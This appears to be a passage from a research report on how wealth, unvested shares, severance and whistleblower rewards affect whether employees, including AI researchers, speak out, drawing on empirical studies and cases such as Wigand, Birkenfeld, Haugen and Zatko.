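Chief executives are the closest match to AI researchers in wealth. In the 2015 draft by Jochem and colleagues, unvested options made up only 18% of what chief executives held in their companies, yet vesting those options early still led more of them to leave. This fits poorly with the freedom claim, which implies that people who already have plenty of money should care less about forfeiting unvested pay. But chief executives may care more about money than researchers do, particularly researchers who took their jobs because they were worried about AI.

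In other respects, chief executives are a poor guide to dissent, because employees who object are often objecting to something the chief executive decided. Ordinary staff have less power, as most AI researchers do, but they usually stand to lose much less money. The option grants that Aldatmaz and colleagues studied prevented only about one in five of the departures expected each year among the staff who received them. A researcher with several million dollars in unvested shares has far more reason to wait, unless someone else will make up the loss.

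AI researchers may see their work differently from lottery winners. A researcher may find hers so absorbing that she keeps doing it long after she needs the salary, or she may come to think it dangerous and want to stop. Her colleagues also became rich when she did, which is rarely true of a lottery winner's colleagues. If they start to leave, or make clear that they plan to stay, their choices may influence hers.

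Much of the evidence on options concerns companies listed in the United States, according to *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a review for a Swedish government agency. Employees of these companies can usually turn vested options into cash quickly if the share price is high enough. Staff at a private AI company may have to wait for a tender offer, so vesting might have less effect on resignations there. In the listing study by Babina and colleagues, the data on individual workers covered 31 states but not California, where many AI companies are based.

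Outside offers may be the most important difference, since a rival can replace the shares a researcher gives up. Companies appear to set option grants according to the risk of losing employees to rivals. The study of option grants on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that companies cut these grants when their state adopted a legal doctrine that made employees less likely to move to rivals, and raised them again if the state later rejected the doctrine. The changes were largest at companies that spent heavily on research and had rivals nearby, as the leading AI companies do.

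However, the early vesting that Jochem and colleagues studied did affect whether executives left. It would not have done so if new employers always replaced forfeited shares, so some executives must have expected to bear at least part of the loss. In the 2015 draft, 169 companies lost a top executive after vesting options early, but only 29 of them lost one to a top job at another company in the sample. The executives who made such a move nearly doubled their annual pay, from $2.5 million to $4.6 million, which would soon make up for a forfeited grant. Others may have retired, taken time off or accepted lower-paid jobs, with nobody to compensate them for unvested options.

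A researcher whose public warning deters rivals from hiring her may be in the same position as an executive with no new employer. The studies of unvested pay are therefore probably a better guide to her decision than to that of a colleague who quietly joins a rival.

### Leaving without speaking

None of these studies measured dissent. Employment records, tax data and patents can show that someone left and sometimes where she went, but not whether she objected to anything or what she said when she left. An engineer who leaves for a better-paid job looks the same in the data as one who resigns because she thinks a product is dangerous.

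The studies could also miss dissent among people who stay. A lottery winner who keeps her job may become much more willing to argue with her manager, because being fired would no longer ruin her. Her earnings would not change, so the prize would appear not to have affected her. So money could still make people more outspoken at work, even though the response among Swedish winners was small. An employee who stays four extra months for her options might likewise spend them complaining loudly or saying nothing.

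Outsiders can learn something even from a silent departure. When chief executives left companies that had accelerated option vesting, the share price fell by 1.5% around the announcement, or about $29 million in market value on average. Jochem and colleagues attribute the fall to disruption, because these companies took 106 days longer than others to find a permanent replacement. A departing researcher rarely attracts that much attention from investors, so she will usually have to tell outsiders why she left if she wants them to know.

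Delay can matter more for a warning than for a career move. Someone who joins a start-up four months late probably loses little. But if a researcher objects to the release of an AI model and waits for her shares to vest before resigning, the model may have been on sale for months by then. She can still criticise the decision, but she can no longer influence it by resigning.

People who want to protest may also respond to money differently from other leavers. Someone who believes that her employer is endangering the public may care less about a vesting date than someone who is bored, and resign before it. The bunching of ordinary resignations after vesting would then overstate how much unvested shares deter dissent. But a protester is also less likely to find a new employer who will replace the shares she would lose, which gives her more reason to wait. If she waits and then leaves without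 explaining why, she would appear in these studies as an ordinary voluntary departure.

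## Statistical studies and experiments on money and whistleblowing

Whistleblowers, unlike people who quit quietly, appear in lawsuits, complaints to regulators and news stories, and researchers have used these records to study how money affects the decision to report. The most direct test of whether wealth frees people to dissent would compare the savings of employees who reported wrongdoing with those of colleagues who knew about it and said nothing. Such studies are hard to find, perhaps because savings are private and silent colleagues rarely admit what they knew.

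A few researchers have measured the wealth of people in related situations. Jiang, He and Wang found that wealthier American audit partners, the senior accountants responsible for checking companies' accounts, do better work, in that their clients later had to correct fewer serious errors. They suggest that wealthier partners have more reason to work hard, and that their wealth reflects their ability. One might instead take the result as a sign that wealth makes people independent, since an auditor sometimes has to tell a paying client unwelcome things.

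*Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* describes a similar pattern among financial advisers. Those whose homes lost value later committed more misconduct than others at the same firm who lived in the same postal district. Some of it was deliberate, such as trading needlessly in clients' accounts to earn fees. Losing money seems to have made these advisers behave worse, but obeying the rules is much easier than reporting an employer who breaks them.

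### Cushion, reward and stake

Most of the remaining evidence concerns particular sums of money rather than a person's total wealth. For a potential whistleblower, such a sum is a cushion if she would still have it after losing her job, a reward if she would receive it for reporting, and a stake if she could lose it by reporting.

A researcher's cash is a financial cushion. Her unvested shares are a stake in the company, and her vested shares are mostly a stake too until she sells them. The claim that wealth frees researchers to dissent is therefore right only if cushions have a large effect on dissent, and the claim that wealth binds them is right only if stakes do.

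Rewards are less directly relevant to AI researchers. The American False Claims Act lets people sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects for breaches of securities law. A researcher who reported that an AI model was dangerous would receive nothing from either programme unless her company had also cheated the government or broken securities law. But studies of rewards help to show how strongly money affects people's decisions about whether to report.

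### Frauds that never come to light

Researchers can count only the wrongdoing that somebody discovers, which can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose 100 companies that grant few stock options commit fraud, and so do 100 companies that grant many. At the companies that grant few, staff report 20 of the frauds and outsiders discover another 30, so researchers see 50 frauds, 40% of them reported by staff. At the companies that grant many, staff report only 10 and outsiders again discover 30, so researchers see 40 frauds, 25% of them reported by staff.

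However, they would see the same 25% if staff with plentiful options had also reported 20 frauds and outsiders, watching those companies more closely, had discovered 60. The 25% could therefore mean that options silenced half the whistleblowers or none of them.

Researchers can get around this problem by studying a change in the law or in public benefits that affected some places and not others. If the amount of hidden wrongdoing stayed about the same, a jump in reports probably means that people became more willing to report. They can also run an experiment in which everyone reads about the same fraud. The researchers then know what wrongdoing there was to report, but participants usually say only what they would do, without risking a real job.

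### What companies do to whistleblowers

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. All had led to shareholder lawsuits, and the researchers left out weak cases, such as those that settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles on each fraud to find out who had first exposed it. The company's own managers or directors had exposed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

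In 37% of the 27 employee cases that Dyck and colleagues examined in detail, the whistleblower concealed their identity (the paper's introduction gives 45%). Of the 17 named employees, 82% said that their employers had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This is a small sample, and some of them may have reported the fraud because they had already lost their jobs, since 29% were involved in lawsuits over unfair dismissal.

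People who expect the harshest treatment are probably the least likely to report. Dyck and colleagues point out that the consequences they observed may therefore be milder than those an average employee would face.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample of about 1,600 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. According to the employees' own lawsuits, companies fired more than a third of them, harassed 16%, threatened 10% and demoted 6%. Only 21% described no retaliation, which is close to what Dyck and colleagues found. Companies opened an internal investigation in 6% of cases.

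Their later careers were less bleak. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find new work. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they lost, although 42% worked in a different industry. People whose careers recovered may be more likely to keep a public profile, so these figures could be too optimistic.

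Dey and colleagues estimated lost income by comparing whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. Whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. The estimate is rough because the records gave the median income of each person's neighbourhood rather than the person's own pay. The losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees. Senior staff may have had more savings to live on while they waited for a good job, which would fit the freedom claim, but they may also have had better contacts.

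For an AI researcher, a lower salary may be a small part of the financial loss from whistleblowing. Losing $3 million in unvested shares would equal more than 460 years of the annual loss that Dey and colleagues estimated.

### Unemployment benefits as a cushion

The best evidence about financial cushions comes from unemployment benefits, which American states sometimes raise or cut sharply. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases, which make losing a job less costly, and found that employees sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety after benefits rose. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all baseless.

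The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor staff relations. This makes it more plausible that benefits worked by reducing the fear of dismissal. If benefits had simply made workers more careless or more inclined to complain, the increase should also have appeared at companies with good relations. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, an abstract of the same research, estimates that a law completely preventing whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This figure is projected from the response to benefits, because no state had such a law to study.

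Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, looked for underreporting indirectly. They reasoned that if losing a job becomes more costly, people with weaker evidence will keep quiet first, and a larger share of the remaining complaints will be justified. After the Great Recession, North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits by half. Dahl and Knepper estimate that the selectivity of harassment complaints there rose by more than 30%. The share of complaints that officials found to have merit also rose when unemployment rose, and it rose more in industries that employed more men.

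This method works without a count of unreported harassment, but it assumes that people can judge the strength of their own cases and that officials did not change their standards at the same time.

Legal protection against dismissal could have a similar effect, though the evidence is mixed. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, but many states have made an exception for workers who blow the whistle or claim compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted the exception. The study measured injuries rather than complaints, so companies may have become safer because workers spoke up or because managers expected them to.

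Dyck and colleagues found no such improvement after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave more protection against dismissal to American employees who reported corporate fraud. The share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. There were so few cases that the fall could be due to chance, and auditors became much more active at the same time, which would reduce everyone else's share. But Dyck and colleagues note that protection against dismissal helps little if colleagues shun the whistleblower, managers stop promoting her or the company goes bankrupt.

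This evidence supports the claim that money frees people to dissent if they depend on their next pay cheque, but it is much less informative about millionaires. Unemployment benefits replace part of a wage for some months, and a worker may need them to pay her rent. A researcher with $10 million in cash can already pay her rent for life, and another $10 million would add little protection. The studies suggest that her first few hundred thousand dollars would make it easier to complain, but they cannot show whether more money would make her any bolder.

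### Payments for reporting

Rewards appear to bring more employees forward. Dyck and colleagues compared health care, where companies often bill the government and whistleblowers can therefore sue for a reward under the False Claims Act, with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds and 14% of the others. Judging by the percentages, fewer than ten health-care whistleblowers account for this gap, but it remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and how hierarchical companies in each industry were. A smaller share of lawsuits were weak in health care than in other industries, so the prospect of money did not seem to attract many baseless claims.

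Dey and colleagues had a better test, based on three US appeals court rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive under the False Claims Act. Each ruling applied only in the states its court covered, so the researchers could compare those states with the rest of the country. Lawsuits rose by 6.9% where expected rewards had increased. The government investigated these suits for 36.5% longer, which suggests that officials took them seriously, and more suits ended in settlements. Employees were no less likely than before to raise the matter inside the company first.

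The 6.9% figure may understate how much whistleblowers' willingness to report increased. Lee, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, found that a company's probability of committing accounting fraud fell by 7% when state reward laws began to cover it. If the appeals courts' rulings also deterred some fraud, whistleblowers had less to report, so their willingness must have increased more to produce the same number of lawsuits.

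Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000. A whistleblower who lost $6,500 a year would take more than 21 years to lose that much, ignoring interest. But the money is uncertain and slow to arrive. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, three settled cases paid whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years. A reward can be more useful to someone with savings, because someone without them may not be able to wait that long.

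Experiments suggest that money can also change how people think about reporting. In research summarised by NC State (2015), participants first said whether they would report a fraud, some with an offer of money and some without. When the researchers then raised the amount, only people who had received an offer at the start became more likely to report. Taylor, one of the researchers, concluded that the initial offer led people to treat the decision as economic, and that an employer offering too little might discourage reports.

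If Taylor is right, a researcher at a company where staff often discuss the value of their shares may learn to think of her job in financial terms, and may then think about giving a warning in the same way. This is speculative, because the experiment tested offers of reward rather than share grants.

Rewards seem to have less effect when people expect retaliation. *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay* describes an experiment in which offering money increased participants' trust in the organisation when the threat of retaliation was low, which made them more willing to report. When the threat was high, money made no significant difference to trust.

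Very large rewards might reduce reporting. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager discovers a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. In the model, managers keep more problems to themselves if the reward for reporting is too large. Similarly, if savings made AI researchers more willing to go public, their managers might stop telling the wealthy ones about troubling test results.

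Employees keep quiet for reasons other than fear of losing money. According to *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that regulators will investigate what they report. An AI researcher with ample savings may still say nothing if she can't think of an authority that would investigate.

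### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied money that could make reporting harder, unlike the cushions and rewards in the other studies, which make it easier. They asked whether companies that publish false accounts grant more stock options to ordinary employees, and whether those that grant more face fewer whistleblowers.

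The sample consisted of 784 cases at 663 American companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2011 (Columbia Business School, 2016). Posner (2016), a writer on corporate law, reports that the companies granted ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49% of the companies' shares during the alleged misreporting, compared with 2.17% before it and 1.67% after it became public. Companies in a comparison group granted 1.62%.

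The misreporting companies that faced a whistleblower had granted options over 1.37% of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% at those that did not. Counting all the options employees held, including earlier grants, the figures were 3.47% and 6.14%. Call and colleagues conclude that companies use options to give employees a reason to keep quiet.

Options might have this effect because exposing a fraud can reduce their value. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. An employee with $1 million in shares would lose $200,000 in such a fall. Options can lose value even faster. Using an option to buy a share at $80 gains her $20 when the shares trade at $100, but nothing after a 20% fall to $80.

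The evidence does not establish that companies grant options to keep employees silent. Call and colleagues describe it as circumstantial, because they could not observe why employees reported or stayed silent. Sloan (2016), in a published *Discussion* of the research, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. One difficulty is that few ordinary employees know about an accounting fraud, so granting options to thousands of them would be an expensive way to silence a handful. Executives who have inflated the share price might have a simpler motive, to save cash by paying staff in overpriced options.

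The lack of whistleblowers could have another cause. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) summarises research suggesting that outsiders who monitor companies look more closely at the quality of their accounts when ordinary staff receive large share grants. If these outsiders discover a fraud first, no employee has a chance to expose it. The 25% figure in the earlier example has this problem, and Call and colleagues could not avoid it entirely because they studied only cases that had come to light. Their sample would also exclude any frauds that stayed hidden because of options, so the study could understate the effect of options.

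Dyck and colleagues tested whether owning shares might instead encourage staff to expose a fraud before it ruins the company. They looked at companies where the average employee held options worth more than $6,699 and found no sign that such holdings explained who exposed frauds. Few AI researchers would notice a sum that small, however.

*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft that Scheetz, Wall and Wilson were still revising, describes an experiment with 211 people who had received options at work. The researchers tried to separate the effect of an option's value from the effect of its vesting date. Participants read about a manager who receives about 80% of her yearly pay in options and discovers that a superior is falsifying the accounts. Some read that a quarter of the options would vest the next day, and others that the first quarter would vest in four years.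 The share price was $30, and the options let the manager buy shares at either $20, which made them valuable, or $40, which made them currently worthless.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline. The average was highest, at 6.04, when valuable options were about to vest, and was 5.80 when worthless options would vest years later. Judging by the overall averages, it was roughly 5.4 or 5.5 in the other two groups.

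The handcuffs claim fits part of this pattern. People with valuable options that were years from vesting had the most to lose from dismissal, and were less willing to report than people whose valuable options would vest the next day. But people with worthless options about to vest had almost nothing to lose, and they were just as reluctant. The differences are also small on a seven-point scale. A separate group without options in the scenario averaged 5.85, not significantly different from the 5.69 average among all option holders. An anonymous hotline may have made the risk of dismissal seem remote to everyone.

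Scheetz and colleagues also found that 65% of participants who would be able to sell their shares said they would do so on discovering the fraud, and most understood that this would be illegal insider trading. Employees who sell first no longer have a stake in the company and can report the fraud without losing money. However, willingness to sell was not correlated with willingness to report, so many people may just want to protect their savings.

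Large rewards for whistleblowing may outweigh the deterrent effect of holding company stock. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment comparing managers paid in restricted stock, which they could not freely sell, with managers paid in stock they could sell at any time. When large rewards were available, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report wrongdoing. Without large rewards, restricted stock could discourage them from reporting. An AI researcher who wants to warn about a dangerous but lawful product usually has locked or unvested shares to protect and no reward for speaking out.

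## What whistleblowers in tobacco, finance and social media paid

Individual whistleblowers' histories give more detail about their finances, including who paid their lawyers and how long they waited for any award. Jeffrey Wigand's is the most useful comparison for AI researchers because he was a senior scientist who warned about a dangerous but lawful product.

### A tobacco scientist's severance and health insurance

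Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson in 1989. He had a staff of 243 and earned about $300,000 a year, more than he had ever made, according to Brenner's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996). He hoped to develop a safer cigarette. He said the company's president eventually told him to drop the subject, which the company denied. In 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), an interview on the American network CBS, he explained that he had stayed because he was well paid and doing anything rash would have put his family at risk.

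Brown & Williamson fired Jeffrey Wigand in March 1993, after he objected to an additive in its pipe tobacco. The company told him his performance was poor. His contract gave him severance pay and health insurance, and he needed the insurance because one of his daughters required expensive daily care. That September the company sued him, saying he had broken a confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance package. 60 Minutes reported that the company also cut off his severance pay and insurance, but a PBS timeline describes only a threat to do so. In November Wigand signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement and kept the insurance.

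The sums were small compared with an AI researcher's shares, but Wigand could not easily replace the insurance. Someone with $10 million in cash could have paid for the child's care and refused to sign. Wigand's case supports the claim that wealth frees people to dissent, because the company's threat worked only on someone who needed its money.

For a while the threat kept him from speaking publicly. In April 1994 he watched the company's chief executive tell Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Wigand was furious, but according to Brenner he could not criticise the testimony publicly without risking his daughter's insurance. He advised the Food and Drug Administration instead, visiting its head under the code name "Research". His contact with the agency was not entirely secret, because he had told Brown & Williamson that officials had contacted him, but it exposed him much less than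 a television interview would have.

Wigand told Lowell Bergman, a 60 Minutes producer, that he could not discuss Brown & Williamson until his severance package ended in March 1995. His confidentiality agreement had no end date, so speaking after March was still a legal risk, but the company would no longer be paying him. He recorded the interview within five months of the package ending. His delay resembles that of an employee who waits for her shares to vest before resigning.

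The company's pressure may also have helped turn him into a whistleblower. Wigand told Brenner that if Brown & Williamson had left him alone, "I probably would have gone away" and found another job. He had come close to getting a well-paid one through a recruiter. Instead, in January 1995, he started teaching at a public high school for about $30,000 a year, a tenth of his old pay. That is a far bigger drop than Dey and colleagues estimated for whistleblowers in general. But Wigand had lost the executive salary before he said anything in public, so if the company fired him for objecting internally, the drop was partly a result of that.

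### Who paid for Wigand's defence

Wigand expected Brown & Williamson to sue him again. He told Bergman that he had no money and worried about how to protect his house if he lost the case. CBS had already paid him $12,000 to analyse documents from another tobacco company, and it reportedly agreed to cover his damages if the interview led to a libel suit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Attorney Softens Criticism of CBS Over Tobacco Story* (1995).

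This help nearly kept the interview off the air. CBS's lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for persuading Wigand to break his confidentiality agreement. Victor Kovner, a lawyer for media companies, had criticised CBS for giving in, but he changed his mind when he learned of the payment and the promise to cover damages, which a court might have seen as inducements to break the agreement. Anyone who supports a dissenter financially could face a similar problem.

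Brenner describes the programme's two most senior journalists, Mike Wallace (its best-known correspondent) and Don Hewitt (its executive producer), as millionaires many times over. Neither resigned when CBS withheld the interview. Wallace fought the decision inside the network and told viewers that it dismayed him. His wealth may have made it easier to complain, but it was not enough to make him leave; he told friends that he was too old to quit on principle.

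In November 1995 Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for theft, fraud and breach of contract. Its lawyers also compiled a 500-page dossier about his private life, which the *Wall Street Journal* investigated and found to rest largely on scanty or contradictory evidence. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who had made a fortune suing asbestos companies, represented Wigand for free and hired investigators to answer the dossier. Scruggs was also one of the main lawyers in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, in which Wigand was a valuable witness. Wigand therefore got an expensive defence without money of his own, but it came from people who needed his evidence.

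Wigand's wife filed for divorce in early 1996. Brenner reports that both of them blamed the company for putting an unbearable strain on the marriage.

Sources disagree about when Wigand was safe from the lawsuit. National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand* links the dismissal to the $368 billion settlement that the tobacco companies announced with state governments in June 1997, and PBS gives the same date. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Insider Timeline* says that the industry agreed to drop the remaining charges in November 1998. Both may be partly right, because the companies abandoned the 1997 deal the following April and signed a new one with most of the states that November. If the later date is right, Wigand lived with the threat for three years. The settlement did not restore his executive's salary.

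### A banker who went to prison and received $104 million

Bradley Birkenfeld had more money than Wigand when he turned against his employer. He worked in Geneva for the Swiss bank UBS, finding rich Americans who wanted secret accounts. His base salary was 180,000 Swiss francs, and in his best year he made about a million francs, or $946,000, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Telling Swiss secrets*, a reprinted series of news articles. He resigned in October 2005 after finding an internal legal document that prohibited much of what his job required. He believed the bank was preparing to blame its staff if the authorities caught them.

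UBS then settled a dispute over Birkenfeld's bonus by paying him 575,000 francs, about $535,000. In December 2006 Congress changed the law so that people who reported large tax frauds could collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, even if they had taken part. Birkenfeld met American prosecutors the following June. He had both money to fall back on and the prospect of a reward, so it is hard to tell how much either influenced him. The reward can't explain everything, since he had complained to UBS's management before the law changed.

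Birkenfeld asked for immunity from prosecution but did not get it. He refused to give prosecutors his clients' names without a subpoena, arguing that Swiss law prohibited it. They came to believe he was protecting his biggest client, although he had named that client to Senate investigators. They had him arrested in May 2008, and he pleaded guilty the next month to conspiring to defraud the United States (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former UBS Banker Sentenced to 40 Months for Aiding Billionaire American Evade*). The judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, ten more than the prosecutors had asked for, and imposed a $30,000 fine and three years' probation (UPI, *UBS whistle-blower gets 40 month-sentence*, 2009).

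He went to prison for helping a client evade taxes, not for reporting UBS. But he might have escaped prosecution if he had kept quiet, since the lead prosecutor told the court that the government probably would not have discovered the fraud without him. A researcher who has committed no crime has much less reason to fear that speaking out will lead to prosecution.

UBS paid $780 million to avoid prosecution and agreed to identify 4,450 American clients, Hamilton (2012) reported in *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million*. The Internal Revenue Service awarded Birkenfeld the $104 million in September 2012, a month after he left prison and more than five years after he first met the prosecutors. He had hoped for billions. The award came to more than $4,600 for every hour he had spent in prison, according to Kocieniewski (2012) in *Whistle-Blower Awarded $104 Million by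 I.R.S*.

Birkenfeld's $104 million award was taxable as ordinary income, and his lawyers were entitled to a share whose size they did not disclose. A law firm he had dismissed in 2008 claimed another 12.5%, or $13 million, and a judge sent that dispute to arbitration, according to ABA Journal's *Law Firm Seeks 12.5 Percent Share of Ex-Banker Birkenfeld's $104M IRS Whistleblower*. Kocieniewski found that some hedge funds were paying tax whistleblowers in advance for a share of any eventual award. Whistleblowers can therefore use a possible award to cover legal help and living costs long before it arrives, but only when the wrongdoing is of a kind that qualifies for one.

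### Money refused and money never paid

Eric Ben-Artzi, a risk officer at Deutsche Bank, turned down an $8.25 million reward from the SEC. He and two other former employees had separately told the SEC in 2010 and 2011 that the bank was hiding large losses. The bank had fired him for criticising how it valued some of its investments, according to IBTimes UK's *Deutsche Bank whistleblower turns down $8.25m US SEC award*. In 2015 Deutsche Bank paid $55 million to settle the SEC's case. The SEC set aside 30% of that, $16.5 million, for whistleblowers, and Ben-Artzi's share was half (City AM's *One of the most ethical bankers of all time turns down multi-million*).

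The Deutsche Bank whistleblower refused his $8.25 million award in 2016 because the SEC had fined the bank, which meant its shareholders paid, but had not punished the executives. He asked for his share to go to "Deutsche Bank and its stakeholders", according to The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank whistleblower rejects €7.3m award*. The refusal may not have been final. Zuckerman, in *SEC Whistleblower Turns Down $8.25M Whistleblower Award*, understood him to be refusing the money only until the authorities held executives responsible.

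When Ben-Artzi refused the award, he wrote that he needed the money "now more than ever", and by 2020 he said that only a near miracle could save him from bankruptcy, according to Schweller (2020), in *SEC Whistleblower Who Turned Down $8.25 Million Award is "Going Broke"*. Invested at 3%, the full award would have brought in almost $250,000 a year before tax. Schweller also points out that the SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund of penalties and takes nothing from harmed investors, so accepting the award would not have cost the shareholders anything more.

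Michael Winston, a former executive at the American mortgage lender Countrywide, lost his job and sued. In 2011 a jury found that the company had punished him for raising concerns and awarded him about $3.8 million. An appeals court overturned the verdict two years later, the *New York Times* reported, leaving him with no award after years in court.

### Four people who left social media companies

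Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents about the harm its services might be doing. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress. That October she told the *New York Times* that she would be fine financially for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. The non-profit Whistleblower Aid provided her lawyers.

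Unlike most AI researchers' wealth, Haugen's came from outside her employer, so Facebook could not cancel it and bad news about Facebook would not reduce its value. However, she made the remark after going public, so it is evidence that the money protected her from the consequences, not that she would have kept quiet without it.

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at the same company, spent much of her time there finding fake accounts that politicians used to mislead the public. When Facebook dismissed her in 2020, it offered her a $64,000 severance package if she signed a non-disparagement agreement, BuzzFeed News reported. She refused. She then described her findings in a message to her colleagues, which reached the press, and the following year she spoke publicly under her own name. An AI researcher with $3 million in shares at stake would have to give up about 47 times as much to do the same.

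Sarah Wynn-Williams had already signed such an agreement when she left Facebook in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a critical memoir of her time there. The company, by then called Meta, took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. That September a British member of parliament said that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy and faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke the order. Meta replied, according to the *Guardian*, that the penalty applied to each serious breach of her 2017 agreement and that she had not had to pay anything so far. Even if Meta never collects, she has to consider the possible penalty before every interview.

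Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security, received the most money of the four. Twitter fired him in January 2022. In June it agreed to pay him about $7 million for lost compensation, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and in July he complained to regulators that the company had misled them about its security. The settlement restricted what he could say publicly about Twitter but let him complain to the government and testify to Congress, and he did both. His case shows that a senior employee can sometimes recover lost pay by negotiating before making a disclosure, and that paying for an employee's silence does not always stop a report to the authorities.

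### The cases compared

| Whistleblower | Money beforehand | Lost or threatened | Money received or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigand, Brown & Williamson | About $300,000 a year; later said he had no money | Job, severance, health insurance; lawsuit | No award; suit dropped after 19 months or three years (sources differ) |
| Birkenfeld, UBS | Up to $946,000 a year; $535,000 bonus settlement | 40-month sentence, $30,000 fine | $104 million before tax and lawyers' fees |
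| Ben-Artzi, Deutsche Bank | Not public | Job; near bankruptcy by 2020 | Refused $8.25 million |
| Winston, Countrywide | Not public | Job | $3.8 million verdict, overturned |
| Haugen, Facebook | Cryptocurrency gains | Salary | No award reported |
| Zhang, Facebook | Not public | Job | Refused $64,000 severance |
| Wynn-Williams, Facebook (Meta) | Not public | Reported $50,000 per breach | Book income, amount not public |
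| Zatko, Twitter | Senior executive's pay | Job and some compensation | About $7 million settlement |

Haugen and Birkenfeld had money to fall back on when they spoke out, while Wigand was living on a teacher's salary and was likely to be sued. Dissent therefore does not require a financial cushion, though Wigand's history suggests that one might have let him speak sooner.

An award is a poor substitute for savings because it arrives so late. Birkenfeld waited more than five years after approaching the government, and Ben-Artzi waited about as long for the award he refused. Zatko received a settlement within five months of his dismissal, but it was compensation from his employer and did not depend on whether regulators agreed with him.

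The strongest evidence that money can delay dissent also comes from Wigand, who waited for his severance package to end. Zhang and Ben-Artzi instead turned down money. All three had a reason to want the money, so they seem to have differed in how much they cared about speaking freely or about the principle at stake.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Counting how many of these people had savings can't show whether wealth makes dissent more likely, because nobody knows how many insiders, rich or not, kept quiet. Suppose ten of twenty famous whistleblowers were rich. If 1,000 rich insiders and 9,000 others had known about similar wrongdoing, the rich would have spoken up at nine times the rate of the others. If 5,000 of each had known, the rates would have been equal.

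Wigand said that he asked a toxicologist at his company to write a memo supporting him about the dangerous additive, and that the toxicologist refused. Brenner suggests that the toxicologist, who declined to comment, may have feared for his job. We know a great deal about Wigand's finances but nothing about his colleague's.

Money can also affect which whistleblowers become famous. Somebody with savings or a free lawyer can keep a dispute going until journalists and legislators notice it, while somebody without either may accept a settlement and sign a confidentiality agreement. This would make rich whistleblowers seem more common than they are. But journalists also like stories of people who lost everything, which would make rich whistleblowers seem less common.

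Large awards also attract attention, which can make whistleblowing look more profitable than it usually is. Most whistleblowers receive no financial award, according to *Whistleblower Rejects $8 Million Award to Protest Revolving Door*, an article by POGO, an American group that investigates government misconduct. Birkenfeld is well known partly because his award was so unusual, which makes his case a poor guide to what other employees can expect.

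### How AI researchers differ

Many AI researchers have more money than Wigand had, but also more to lose. A researcher with several million dollars in cash could replace Wigand's salary, health insurance and free lawyer. But if she also had $3 million in unvested shares, resigning would cost her the equivalent of ten years of his executive pay. An AI company usually can't threaten a rich researcher with hardship, as Brown & Williamson could threaten Wigand, but only with being less rich. None of these cases tests how well that threat keeps people silent.

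Job prospects also differ. When Wigand joined Brown & Williamson, friends warned him that he could never return from tobacco to health care. After his dismissal he gave two senior people at the company and its parent as references, and was surprised when no other corporation hired him quickly. AI researchers have skills that many employers want, including universities and companies that do not build the most advanced models. A researcher who criticises one company may find work at another. If she criticises the whole industry, her position is closer to Wigand's, although she may have enough savings to live on a teacher's salary without hardship.

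Whether the reported conduct was illegal may matter more than either. Birkenfeld and Ben-Artzi reported violations of tax and securities law, and the government could reward them because it had recovered money from the banks. People who warn about a danger that breaks no law get no such reward.

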